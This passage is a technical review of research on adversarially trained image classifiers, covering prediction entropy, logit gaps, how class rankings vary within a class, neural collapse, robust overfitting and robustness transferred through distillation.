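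The highest possible entropy with ten classes is 2.30 nats. In four of the CIFAR-10 networks, most pictures had low entropy, with a peak near 0.1 and a mean of about 0.6. In another four, entropy was spread almost evenly between about 0.6 and 1.8. Two networks with the same architecture, a WideResNet with 28 layers, fell into different groups:

| | Low-entropy network | High-entropy network |
|---|---|---|
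| Clean accuracy | 87.5% | 92.4% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 63.4% | 67.3% |
| Clean entropy, in nats | peak near 0.1 | about 0.6 to 1.8 |

The network with higher entropy was also more accurate, both with and without an attack, so its wider spread did not result from more mistakes.

The paper mainly aimed to test attacks that change a network's uncertainty. For each picture, the researchers searched for the highest and lowest entropy that a permitted perturbation could produce. The average difference between the two was 0.35 to 0.38 nats in the high-entropy group and 0.56 to 0.82 in the low-entropy group. They concluded that adversarial training also protects estimates of uncertainty. But a narrow range does not always indicate protection, since a very high temperature would make every prediction nearly uniform and leave almost no range.

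*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) found that, under an attack aimed at entropy, the adversarially trained network had lower accuracy and a higher loss than the undefended one at every perturbation strength.

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, also found that some very robust networks make confident predictions. They wanted to know which robust networks make good teachers, whose outputs a smaller network can learn from. One of the most robust, with 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, gave low-entropy predictions, while another with only 56.9% gave a much broader range of entropies. The low-entropy WideResNet in the table above also had low entropy in their tests.

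However, they measured entropy on attacked training pictures, on which adversarially trained networks can become confident late in training. The attacks were also designed to fool the smaller network, so they may have had little effect on the teachers. The results show that a robust network can be confident, but not how its confidence compares with that of a standard network of the same design.

High entropy does not guarantee robustness. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained a small six-layer network by reinforcement learning. The network picked a class at random, partly according to its own probabilities, and received a reward if it was right. Its predictions had higher entropy than those of a standard network and an adversarially trained one over a range of perturbation sizes. But its accuracy under the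 first attack in AutoAttack was only 16.7%, compared with 15.4% for the standard network and 24.9% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarial training was weak, using one-step attacks with a perturbation limit of 3/255.

Higher entropy may still help during adversarial training. In *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022) added a term rewarding higher entropy to TRADES, and a ResNet-18 trained this way resisted AutoAttack better on CIFAR-10. They also analysed pairs of two-class networks whose predicted classes match under every permitted perturbation. Under certain conditions, the network with higher entropy has a smaller TRADES penalty. Both networks are equally robust, so the smaller penalty is not itself a gain in robustness, but the researchers argue that it makes the training problem easier to solve.

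### A model of the logits

Seguin and colleagues developed a mathematical model to explain why small gaps and robustness go together. It holds the largest logit fixed and approximates the values of the other logits that minimise the cross-entropy loss. When the network classifies a picture correctly, all the wrong classes get the same logit. When it misclassifies the picture, the true class gets one value and the remaining wrong classes share another.

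The researchers then use the model to estimate how much a one-step attack shrinks the gap on correctly classified pictures. One part of the shrinkage is proportional to the square of the original gap. If that were the only part, doubling the gap would quadruple the shrinkage and so double the fraction of the gap that is lost. The researchers therefore predict that a network with large gaps and almost no training errors will be easy to attack.

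The calculation gives all correctly classified pictures the same gap, so its prediction is only about differences between networks. This doesn't conflict with their finding that, within one network, pictures with larger gaps are more robust.

They also point out that in the model's solutions for misclassified pictures, the largest logit must be above 3.5, which is close to the average they observed in robust networks. This is weak support, because 3.5 is a minimum for misclassified pictures and the model does not predict the average over all pictures.

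The model can help explain smaller gaps, but not more varied rankings. For every correctly classified frog, it gives all nine wrong classes the same logit, so they have no order that could change from one frog picture to the next.

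## How predictions differ between images of the same class

Trained networks do rank the nine wrong classes, and Seguin and colleagues tested how much that ranking depends on the individual image. They compared three standard and three adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, trained from different random seeds, again using the adversarially trained ones from epoch 40. On CIFAR-10, the standard networks had 94.5% clean accuracy and the adversarially trained ones 74.0%.

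### The overlap experiment

The researchers computed the average overlap between the class rankings of paired networks. Each pair contained two adversarially trained networks, two standard ones, or one of each.

Two adversarially trained networks' class rankings for the same CIFAR-10 picture overlapped much more than those of one adversarially trained and one standard network. They also overlapped more than those of two standard networks, although the adversarially trained networks made almost five times as many mistakes and so could have disagreed more often. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that the share of pictures on which two networks choose different top classes is at most the sum of their error rates. Two of the standard networks could therefore disagree on the top class for at most 11% of pictures, and two of the adversarially trained networks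 for at most 52%.

Seguin and colleagues shuffled the images within each class, so that the two networks being compared ranked the classes for different images of the same class. The overlap between the rankings of adversarially trained networks then fell below the overlap between those of standard networks. The researchers concluded that adversarially trained networks produce logits "more specifically tailored to the individual image".

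Shuffling also helped explain the low overlap in mixed pairs. After the shuffle, adversarially trained networks no longer overlapped more with each other than with standard networks. Seguin and colleagues therefore attributed the original difference to how the networks respond to individual pictures, not to their average outputs. If the cause had been a different typical ranking for frogs in each kind of network, with cat second in one and deer second in the other, the difference would have remained after shuffling because it would be the same for every frog.

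### The exception on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, at depths below 10, the predictions of two standard networks for the same picture overlapped more than those of two adversarially trained networks. Beyond that depth, the adversarially trained networks' predictions overlapped more. Shuffling still reduced overlap more for the adversarially trained networks than for the standard ones.

Accuracy may explain the exception. Overlap in first place makes up the whole score at *k* = 1 but only a tenth of it at *k* = 10. The adversarially trained networks misclassify about half of the CIFAR-100 pictures, so two of them may often rank different classes first but have similar classes near the top. For example, one network might rank the classes for a picture as beaver, otter, seal and another as seal, beaver, otter, which gives overlaps of 0, 0.5 and 1 at the first three depths.

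On CIFAR-100, shuffling also reduced the difference between adversarially trained pairs and mixed pairs but did not eliminate it, so the two kinds of network may have somewhat different typical rankings there.

### Which pictures get confident predictions

A network can also be more confident about some pictures of a class than about others. Seguin and colleagues ranked the 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures of each class by each network's confidence. They counted the pictures whose ranks in two networks differed by more than half the maximum, or about 500 places.

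An average of 11.8% of pictures were that far apart between a standard and an adversarially trained network, compared with about 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. Two random orderings would put 25% of pictures that far apart, so the standard and adversarially trained networks disagreed at almost half the rate expected by chance. The lower confidence of adversarially trained networks alone cannot explain this, because an equal drop for every picture would leave the order unchanged.

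Both kinds of network were confident about some frogs on white backgrounds and unsure about some ambiguous pictures. The adversarially trained networks were confident mainly when the frog's shape stood out clearly, while the standard networks were also confident about many frogs in more complex scenes. Adversarial training therefore changes which frogs get a confident prediction, but this comparison covers only the top-ranked class.

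### Pictures with similar logits

Seguin and colleagues looked for a possible source of the variation in rankings among pictures with similar logits. They chose a seed picture from each of five CIFAR-10 classes and found the five pictures whose logits were closest to the seed's by cosine similarity. This measure compares the directions of two logit vectors and ignores their magnitudes, so doubling all of a picture's logits would not change its neighbours.

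In the standard network, most neighbours belonged to the seed picture's class but varied in appearance. In the adversarially trained network, the neighbours resembled the seed picture in colour and shape, even when they belonged to other classes. If an adversarially trained network's logits vary with colour and shape, two frogs that look different should tend to get different class rankings.

The researchers called this a promising lead and left a fuller analysis to later work. Five seed images are too few to establish it. A network that misclassifies 26% of images would also place some of them near other classes, whatever features it used.

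### How much mistakes could explain

The main weakness of the overlap experiment is that the standard and adversarially trained networks differ in accuracy. This matters most at *k* = 1, where the average overlap is the share of comparisons in which the two rankings have the same top class. After shuffling, this share must be about 0.89 (0.945 squared) or 0.90 for the standard networks. For the adversarially trained networks, it must be between about 0.55 and 0.62, depending on how often two wrong predictions are the same class. These figures assume equal accuracy in every class, and unequal accuracy would raise them somewhat. So at *k* = 1, accuracy alone puts the overlap of the adversarially trained networks well below that of the standard ones.

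Seguin and colleagues do not mention restricting the overlap test to correct predictions, though in a related analysis they averaged the logits for each class over correct predictions only.

Mistakes alone could produce the whole CIFAR-10 pattern, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose every network ranks the classes in the same order (frog, cat, deer and so on) for every frog it classifies correctly, and only swaps frog and cat when it makes a mistake. Suppose also that two adversarially trained networks make mistakes on exactly the same pictures, while two standard networks make theirs independently.

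If both networks are right, or both are wrong, their rankings match and AO@3 is 1. If only one is right, the overlaps at the three depths are 0, 1 and 1, so AO@3 is 0.67. After shuffling, only one network is right in 2 × 0.74 × 0.26, or 38.5%, of comparisons between the adversarially trained networks. For the standard networks, this share is 10.4% before and after shuffling.

| Average AO@3 in the example | Adversarially trained pair | Standard pair |
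|---|---|---|
| Same picture | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Shuffled within the class | 0.87 | 0.97 |

As in the experiment, the adversarially trained pair starts higher and ends lower, yet the alternatives never vary among correctly classified frogs. The mistakes are a form of within-class variation, since the network classifies some frogs as cats, but they are not evidence that it ranks the alternatives differently for frogs it classifies correctly.

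The example probably exaggerates how independent the standard networks' mistakes are. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how often networks are right or wrong on the same pictures, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which both networks are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the share expected from their accuracies if their mistakes were independent. Kappa is 0 when the mistakes coincide only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they coincide completely. Among sixteen standard networks trained on ImageNet, the highest kappa for any pair was 0.793.

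That value may be too high. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) reanalysed some of the data and traced the very high values to how the earlier study combined ImageNet classes into broader categories, which biased different networks towards the same answers.

A simple swap also has less effect at larger depths. At *k* = 9, the mistakes in the invented example would lower the shuffled overlap by only 0.04 for the adversarially trained pair and 0.01 for the standard pair. A wide gap at large depths would therefore be harder to explain by mistakes, unless they rearranged much more of the ranking. Seguin and colleagues plot their overlap results as curves without listing the values, so it is difficult to estimate how much of the gap mistakes could explain.

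### A control for mistakes

A better test would repeat the experiment using only the pictures that all six networks classify correctly, and would delete the true class from every ranking. In the invented example, the overlap would then be 1 in every case. If adversarially trained networks still showed less overlap than standard ones after shuffling, misclassified pictures could not be the reason.

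All six networks need to be tested on the same pictures. If each were tested on every picture it classified correctly, the adversarially trained networks would be tested on about 74% of the test set and the standard ones on 94.5%. The extra pictures would probably be harder and might have more varied alternatives to the correct class. Using the same pictures for all six avoids this imbalance but leaves out many of the ambiguous pictures on which rankings may vary most.

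Another option is to stop standard training early, when the network reaches about 74% accuracy. That would keep the ambiguous pictures in the comparison. But a partly trained network may differ from a finished one in other ways, so this would work better as a second check than as a replacement.

Cohen's kappa could show how many mistakes two networks share, but it could not replace the test because it ignores the order of the alternatives. It is also hard to interpret when the networks differ in accuracy. If one network is 94.5% accurate and another is 74.0% accurate, the agreement expected by chance is 71.4%. Agreement is highest, at 79.5%, when the second network misclassifies every picture that the first does, but kappa is still only 0.28.

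### Evidence from other networks

No published study appears to have repeated the shuffling test, whether on larger convolutional networks, vision transformers or vision-language models. Several studies have compared networks on the same picture, as in the first half of the experiment.

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) is the closest match in architecture and data. It compares the features of pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1. Two standard networks scored 0.967, two adversarially trained networks scored 0.937, and one of each scored 0.536.

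The low score for the mixed pair fits what Seguin and colleagues found. But the comparison used 1,000 training pictures drawn from the whole dataset, so CKA also reflects differences between classes. Two standard networks could score highly mainly because both separate the same ten classes, even if they represented the differences among frog pictures in different ways.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether two networks ignore the same changes to a picture. They altered random noise until one network gave it nearly the same features as a real picture, then measured how similar the other network's features were for the two inputs. The similarity averaged about 0.94 for pairs of adversarially trained networks and 0.58 for pairs of standard networks. This suggests that adversarially trained networks respond to more of the same properties of a picture, which could help explain why they rank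 the classes similarly.

#### Different architectures

*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) reported that networks with different architectures become more similar as they become more robust. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested this with convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, on a subset of 100 ImageNet classes and on CIFAR-10. It compared networks with different architectures trained to resist perturbations of the same size. As that size increased, the networks agreed less often on the top class for clean images.

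Accuracy also complicates this result. On ImageNet, the standard networks had clean accuracies between 70% and 78%, and the most robust ones between 53% and 70%. Klabunde and colleagues therefore calculated the lowest and highest agreement possible at those accuracies. Within that range, agreement rose with robustness.

Raw and relative agreement can move in opposite directions because the lowest possible agreement depends on accuracy. Two networks with 75% accuracy must agree on at least 50% of images, so an agreement of 75% is halfway between the minimum and 100%. At 60% accuracy, the minimum is 20%, so an agreement of 70% is more than 60% of the way from the minimum to 100%. However, the researchers noted that the minimum is unrealistic because it requires two networks never to make the same mistake.

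They traced much of the disagreement on ImageNet to the final layer, because the features just before it grew more similar as robustness increased. When they replaced the final layers of the most robust networks with newly trained ones, accuracy fell, but the networks agreed more than before and more than standard networks did, except in pairs that included a ResNet-18.

Klabunde and colleagues compared different architectures, whereas Seguin and colleagues used only one. Two adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks may agree closely partly because they have the same design. But Klabunde and colleagues compared only top classes and probabilities, not full class rankings, so their results do not show whether the ranking of the other classes also differs more between architectures than within one.

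#### Agreement about pictures within a class

Qian and colleagues came closer to measuring within-class variation. For a pair of classes such as cars and planes, they found the direction in a network's features that best separates the two, and used each picture's position along it as a score from car-like to plane-like. They then correlated two networks' scores over the pictures of one class. A high correlation for cars means that both networks score the same cars as most plane-like.

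Unlike average overlap, this correlation stays the same if a network scores one class higher overall, because that shifts all its scores equally. Qian and colleagues designed it to separate agreement about individual pictures from accuracy. The average correlation among nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks, including transformers, was 0.69. Correlations between these networks and standard ones were much lower.

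This supports the same-picture result of Seguin and colleagues in larger networks and across architectures, but it does not show whether rankings vary more after adversarial training. Correlation does not depend on scale, so two networks whose scores hardly vary between cars can correlate as strongly as two whose scores vary widely. Shuffling the cars would bring the expected correlation to zero for both pairs.

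The measurements also used 3,200 pictures of objects placed on natural scenes instead of ImageNet photographs. Qian and colleagues fitted new directions to the features, so the scores are not the networks' own logits. The original logits might have correlated less, because Klabunde and colleagues found that newly fitted final layers agree more than the original ones.

#### Unusual pictures and vision-language models

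Large robust networks can still disagree about pictures that are very different from their training images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which the two robust ImageNet networks in a pair favoured different classes, such as lion and race car.

For each picture, the researchers then compared which of the two classes was favoured by each of 17 other robust networks. Pairs of these networks agreed 67.2% of the time on average, while pairs of people agreed 81.3% of the time. Random choices would give 50% agreement. Because the researchers built the pictures to make robust networks disagree, agreement on ordinary photographs could be much higher.

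Vision-language models classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. *AGFT* (2026) describes an adversarial training method for CLIP, a widely used vision-language model. It trains CLIP to match the original model's temperature-adjusted probabilities for all the descriptions, instead of a single correct label. The training target therefore includes a ranking of the alternatives, which may vary from one frog image to another. Any variation within a class could come largely from the original model, so the results for ResNet-18 may not apply to CLIP models trained this way.

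## Within-class variation on training data, on test data and under different robust training methods

Seguin and colleagues tested class rankings in adversarially trained networks from a single epoch. But several groups have measured how much a class's features vary over a whole training run, under TRADES as well as ordinary adversarial training.

In the notation of Papyan and colleagues, the last layer computes the logits as $z = Wh + b$, with weights $W$ and constants $b$. If a frog picture's features $h$ are the average for frogs, $\mu$, plus that picture's own deviation $d$, then

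$$z = (W\mu + b) + Wd$$

The part in brackets is the same for every frog, so only $Wd$ can make the outputs for two frogs differ. Complete neural collapse would make $d$ zero.

### Collapse in standard networks

Even on training images, the degree of collapse varies by dataset. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in Papyan and colleagues' original experiments, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet.

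Within-class variation also depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the network's weights. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained small networks more than 3,900 times and measured within-class variation with a metric called NC1. In one comparison on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, NC1 ended at 0.05 with stochastic gradient descent and 0.20 with AdamW, another common optimizer. In another comparison, two runs reached almost the same training loss but differed considerably in their degree of neural collapse. A fair comparison of standard and adversarial training therefore needs the same optimizer and settings for both.

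The collapse of within-class variation on training pictures does not carry over to new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained standard networks on five datasets until they made no training errors, then continued until the loss was close to zero. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the variation appeared to approach zero on training pictures but not on test pictures, and none of the other test sets collapsed either.

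Hui and colleagues also varied the number of CIFAR-10 training pictures from 12,500 to 50,000. With more pictures, the features varied less on the test set but more on the training set, at least when training stopped. They note that a network trained for less than one epoch would not collapse on its training data, because training would end before the network could fit that data. Something similar may apply to the strongest robust networks, which are trained on many synthetic pictures, with each one used less often.

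### Adversarial training and TRADES

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, made the most direct comparison of robust training methods. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG, an older convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs of each. Training lasted 400 epochs, long enough for the networks to classify every training picture correctly, including the attacked versions in adversarial training. The main attacks used the usual perturbation limit and step size.

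Adversarial training also led to neural collapse. The features of each class clustered around their mean for both clean and attacked training images. The clusters were looser than in standard networks, and looser for attacked images than for clean ones. Each class's clean and attacked means moved apart early in training, then came back together until they pointed in almost the same direction.

In the standard networks, attacks destroyed the collapse, although random noise of similar size barely affected it. The features of an attacked frog image moved close to the direction of some other class's mean, which is about 96 degrees from the frog mean when ten classes are equally spaced. The features of attacked frog images therefore varied widely, even when those of the clean images were nearly identical.

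With TRADES, the features did not collapse, even though both parts of its loss approached zero, as in a network that has fitted its training data. Within-class variation was roughly ten times that found with adversarial training, on both clean and attacked pictures, and the class means did not become equally spaced. The same difference between the two methods appeared on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Su and colleagues concluded that a network can be robust without neural collapse.

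Robust networks therefore do not always have greater within-class variation. After a long training run, an adversarially trained network's features can vary much less on training images than a TRADES network's, and probably less than they did at an earlier epoch.

NC1 can also rise when the variation within classes stays the same but the class means move closer together. Cao, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Prevalence of simplex compression in adversarial deep neural networks*, reported that the arrangement of class means shrinks under adversarial training, and shrinks more when larger perturbations are permitted. In the earlier example, the feature values were 4, 5 and 6 for cats and −4, −5 and −6 for trucks, and NC1 was 0.013. If the values became 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 for cats and −1.5, −2.5 and −3.5 for trucks, the pictures of each class would be as far apart as before, but NC1 would be 0.053, four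 times as high. With the same final layer, the logits would vary just as much within each class, but the gaps between classes would halve. Some of the higher NC1 after adversarial training may be due to these smaller gaps.

### Test pictures and the effect of mistakes

On test pictures, Su and colleagues also found no collapse in standard networks, and robust networks were further from collapse. This agrees with the lower overlap that Seguin and colleagues measured after shuffling, but robust networks make more mistakes, which weakens both results.

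An extreme example gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the features of every test picture land exactly on one of ten equally spaced points, one per class, and the mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. If the accuracy is $a$, the average for true frogs lies a fraction $s = (10a-1)/9$ of the way from the centre to the frog point. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance is then

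$$\frac{1-s^2}{s^2}$$

The ratio is 0.13 at 94.5% clean accuracy, which is the accuracy of the standard ResNet-18 that Seguin and colleagues trained. It is 0.98, about seven times as high, at 74.0%, the accuracy of their adversarially trained ResNet-18. Yet in both networks, all correctly classified frog images have identical features.

Hui and colleagues avoided this problem with a second measure. They grouped the test features into as many clusters as there are classes, ignoring the labels, and measured how far each picture lay from its nearest cluster centre. In the example, the result would be zero for both networks. For their standard ResNet-18, it was lower than the variation around the true class's mean but did not approach zero, so mistakes only partly explain why the test features failed to collapse. Applying the same measure to robust networks would help show how much of their extra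 variation comes from mistakes.

### Robust overfitting

Few researchers use the final network from a long adversarial training run, because adversarial accuracy on test pictures usually peaks much earlier. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Adversarial accuracy on training pictures keeps rising, while on test pictures it rises briefly after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls. Standard training usually doesn't have this problem.

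They found the same pattern on four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers:

| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Best adversarial accuracy | Final adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

TRADES overfits too. When Rice and colleagues ran its public code to the end, adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. They also found that ordinary adversarial training, stopped at its best epoch, matched the TRADES result that had seemed a clear improvement. Neither lowering the learning rate more gradually nor using larger networks prevented the decline. Several common remedies for overfitting helped, but none did better on its own than stopping early.

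Early stopping is also easy to do. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, checked adversarial accuracy on them during training and kept the version of the network that scored highest. For a ResNet-18, this gave an adversarial accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when they chose the epoch using the test set. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 additional images clearly improved adversarial accuracy, raising it to 59.8%.

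*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, which early stopping and averaging a network's weights over training only partly relieve. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a different formulation of the training objective eliminated robust overfitting in its experiments.

Early stopping keeps a network that has not yet fitted its training data and so has probably not collapsed. Seguin and colleagues used networks from epoch 40, which was also before the first learning rate cut, but they did not choose them to avoid robust overfitting. The class rankings might have varied by a different amount in later networks. The collapse that Su and colleagues found does not show that the rankings would have varied less on test pictures, because the features did not collapse there.

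### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied what else changes between the best epoch and the last, focusing on features that count towards more than one class, such as wheels, which both automobiles and trucks have. For each class, they calculated how much each feature contributed to the class's logit and averaged this over attacked test images. They then calculated the cosine similarity of these averages for every pair of classes and added up the positive values.

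For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this score was 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 at the best epoch (108) and 9.0 at the last (200). Adversarial accuracy also rose and then fell, from 36.9% to 47.8% to 42.5% at the same epochs. When the network learned from another network's probabilities as well as the labels, the score hardly fell after the best epoch.

Wei and colleagues suggest that features shared between classes help early in training, since wheels rule out frogs and birds. But wheels also raise the truck logit for a picture of an automobile, and the label assigns "truck" zero probability. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by relying less on wheels, which makes it less robust on new pictures.

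They support this with a simplified three-class model, in which each class has one feature of its own and each pair of classes shares one. Every feature that is present has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and an attacker can shift it by up to $\varepsilon$. The best weight on a class's own feature is proportional to $\mu - 2\varepsilon$, and the best weight on a shared feature is proportional to

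$$\mu - 2\varepsilon - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

or zero if this is negative. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, training drops the shared features once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.36, but keeps each class's own feature until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5. They also prove that giving the shared features more weight, up to the weight of a class's own feature, would make the classifier more robust. However, the model shows what happens as attacks get stronger, whereas robust overfitting develops over time with attacks of constant strength. It makes the explanation plausible without showing that it is correct.

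The score uses class averages, so it does not measure within-class variation. Wei and colleagues also compared individual pictures by averaging the similarity over all pairs from two classes. These averages stayed near zero throughout adversarial training, which they attributed to high variance among the pictures. This suggests that an adversarially trained network uses quite different features for different pictures of the same class, but they do not report the same measurement for standard training.

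### Why feature variation does not determine second place

Even a reliable measure of feature variation would not show whether the classes ranked second and third differ from one frog picture to the next. When collapse is nearly complete, the wrong classes have almost equal scores, so small deviations can decide their order. If their average scores were exactly equal, shrinking every deviation to a thousandth of its size would not change their order for any picture.

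How often two wrong classes swap order depends on how large the deviations are compared with the average difference between the classes' logits. In a network without collapse, the cat logit for frog pictures might be on average 1 higher than the deer logit, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between pictures. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the deer logit is higher for only about 0.04% of frog pictures. In a nearly collapsed network, the average difference might be 0.01 and the standard deviation 0.03. The deer logit would then be higher for 37% of frog pictures, although the difference varies only a tenth as much.

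A TRADES network could resemble the first case, since its class means are not equally spaced and some wrong classes may consistently be closer to frog than others. Its class rankings could be more consistent than those of a fully adversarially trained network, even though its features vary about ten times as much.

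## What the ranking of the less likely classes contains

Seguin and colleagues adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and found that the networks ranked the classes similarly for the same picture. Noise specific to each network would not produce this agreement. The result is therefore evidence that the lower ranks are not mostly noise in adversarially trained networks, even if tiny differences between pictures can decide which class comes second.

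The lower ranks also predict mistakes. The researchers averaged each class's logits over the pictures a network classified correctly. When the network made a mistake, with or without an attack, it mostly chose one of the wrong classes with the highest averages. This was true after both kinds of training, although the mistakes of adversarially trained networks were spread over slightly more classes.

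Those averages describe only the typical ranking for a class. Seguin and colleagues used distillation to find out whether the outputs for individual pictures contain something that makes a network robust.

### Robustness from clean pictures

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. An ordinary label gives "frog" a probability of 1, whereas a teacher's output, called a soft label, might give frog 0.6, cat 0.3 and bird 0.1. The usual loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two networks' predictions, often at a raised temperature.

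In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) trained student networks on clean CIFAR-10 images only, then attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. Some students were MobileNetV2 networks, a small design for mobile devices.

| Teacher | Student | Teacher's clean / adversarial accuracy | Student's clean / adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 94.8% / 0.0% | 94.9% / 0.0% |
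| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 76.5% / 44.5% | 76.1% / 40.1% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | 76.5% / 44.5% | 76.9% / 38.2% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet | MobileNetV2 | 84.4% / 45.8% | 92.5% / 5.5% |
| TRADES WideResNet | MobileNetV2 | 84.9% / 56.6% | 85.6% / 21.7% |

The students of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 were trained only on clean images, so their robustness must have come from the teacher's outputs on those images. But the WideResNets passed on much less robustness, and on CIFAR-100 a teacher with 28.4% adversarial accuracy produced a student with 1.3%. Giving the true labels just 5% of the weight in the CIFAR-100 loss reduced the student's adversarial accuracy to 0.02% and raised its clean accuracy from 25.5% to 75.9%.

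The student of the adversarially trained WideResNet was more accurate on clean pictures than its teacher. The teacher's outputs on the training pictures may therefore have been close to the true labels, as tends to happen late in adversarial training. Seguin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they took teachers from different epochs. The student of the epoch-20 teacher reached nearly 40% adversarial accuracy, and the student of the epoch-200 teacher had none, although that teacher was still robust. The researchers attribute this to late teachers' large logit gaps on the training pictures, which are the only pictures the student sees.

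*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports a related result for certified accuracy, the share of pictures for which a proof rules out any successful attack within the limit. The student networks copied their teachers' features on clean pictures. Replacing the adversarially trained teachers with standard ones markedly lowered certified accuracy, to below that of a comparable method. So an adversarially trained network's response to clean pictures can help make another network robust, though this result concerns features, not class rankings.

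### Changing the teacher's logits

Seguin and colleagues used a ResNet-18 as both teacher and student, with the teacher taken from epoch 40. They trained the student to minimise the absolute differences between its logits and the teacher's. Each training picture had one fixed target, the average of the teacher's logits over several batches and random alterations such as crops and flips. With these targets unchanged, the student reached 30.4% adversarial accuracy, compared with the teacher's 41.5%.

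The researchers then kept the *k* largest logits of each target and shuffled the remaining values among the other classes. Suppose a target has logits of 3 for frog, 2 for cat, 1 for bird and 0 for deer. With *k* = 2, bird and deer might swap values. In another version, they replaced the remaining values with their average, so bird and deer would both get 0.5. The two versions gave similar results.

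Keeping the top three logits preserved almost 80% of the student's robustness. Preserving 99% required the top seven, so even the order of classes well below second place mattered.

| Target for the student | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits unchanged | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Top class kept, the rest shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| Top class kept, teacher's errors corrected, the rest shuffled | 92.1% | 0.1% |
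| Adversarially trained teacher's values in a standard network's class order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

Shuffling the teacher's logits below the top class preserves its prediction, its confidence and the set of logit values. It removes only the information about which wrong class had which value. The student's adversarial accuracy fell by more than half, so much of its robustness depended on that information.

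The remaining 13.3% could have come from the teacher's confidence in each picture or from its mistakes. To remove the mistakes but keep the confidence the same, the researchers swapped the logits of the predicted class and the true class for the 19.6% of training pictures that the teacher misclassified. Adversarial accuracy fell to 0.1%, so confidence alone transferred almost no robustness.

Seguin and colleagues conclude that the teacher's mistakes contain information about how classes are related. If the teacher classifies a picture of a cat as a frog, the student learns from the target that this cat resembles frogs.

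Another possible explanation is that the teacher misclassifies pictures that it cannot separate by features that survive an attack. Correcting those targets would then push the student towards more fragile features, which would also explain why its clean accuracy rose so much. To tell the two explanations apart, one could train the student without the misclassified pictures. If fragile features are the cause, the student should then keep some robustness.

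The targets also affected the student's earlier layers. The researchers measured how widely attacked versions of the same picture spread in each layer's features. In the students with corrected or hybrid targets, the spread grew quickly in the early layers, as it did in a standard network.

### Why the hybrid result is inconclusive

The last row of the table comes from a hybrid target, which assigns the adversarially trained teacher's logit values to the classes in the order a standard network ranks them. For example, if the teacher gives frog 3, cat 2 and bird 1, and the standard network ranks the classes frog, deer, cat, the hybrid gives frog 3, deer 2 and cat 1. The student is not robust at all, so logit values typical of adversarial training are not enough to produce robustness, but this result does not establish that within-class variation causes it.

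The hybrid also changes the top class. A standard network probably ranks the true class first for most of the training pictures that the adversarially trained teacher misclassified, so the hybrid corrects most of those mistakes. In the earlier experiment that kept only the top class, correcting them removed nearly all the robustness. The hybrid student could therefore have failed even if the order of the lower classes made no difference.

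The hybrid replaces each class's typical ranking as well as the differences between pictures. This may matter less on CIFAR-10, where the typical rankings of the two kinds of network differed little in the earlier shuffling test.

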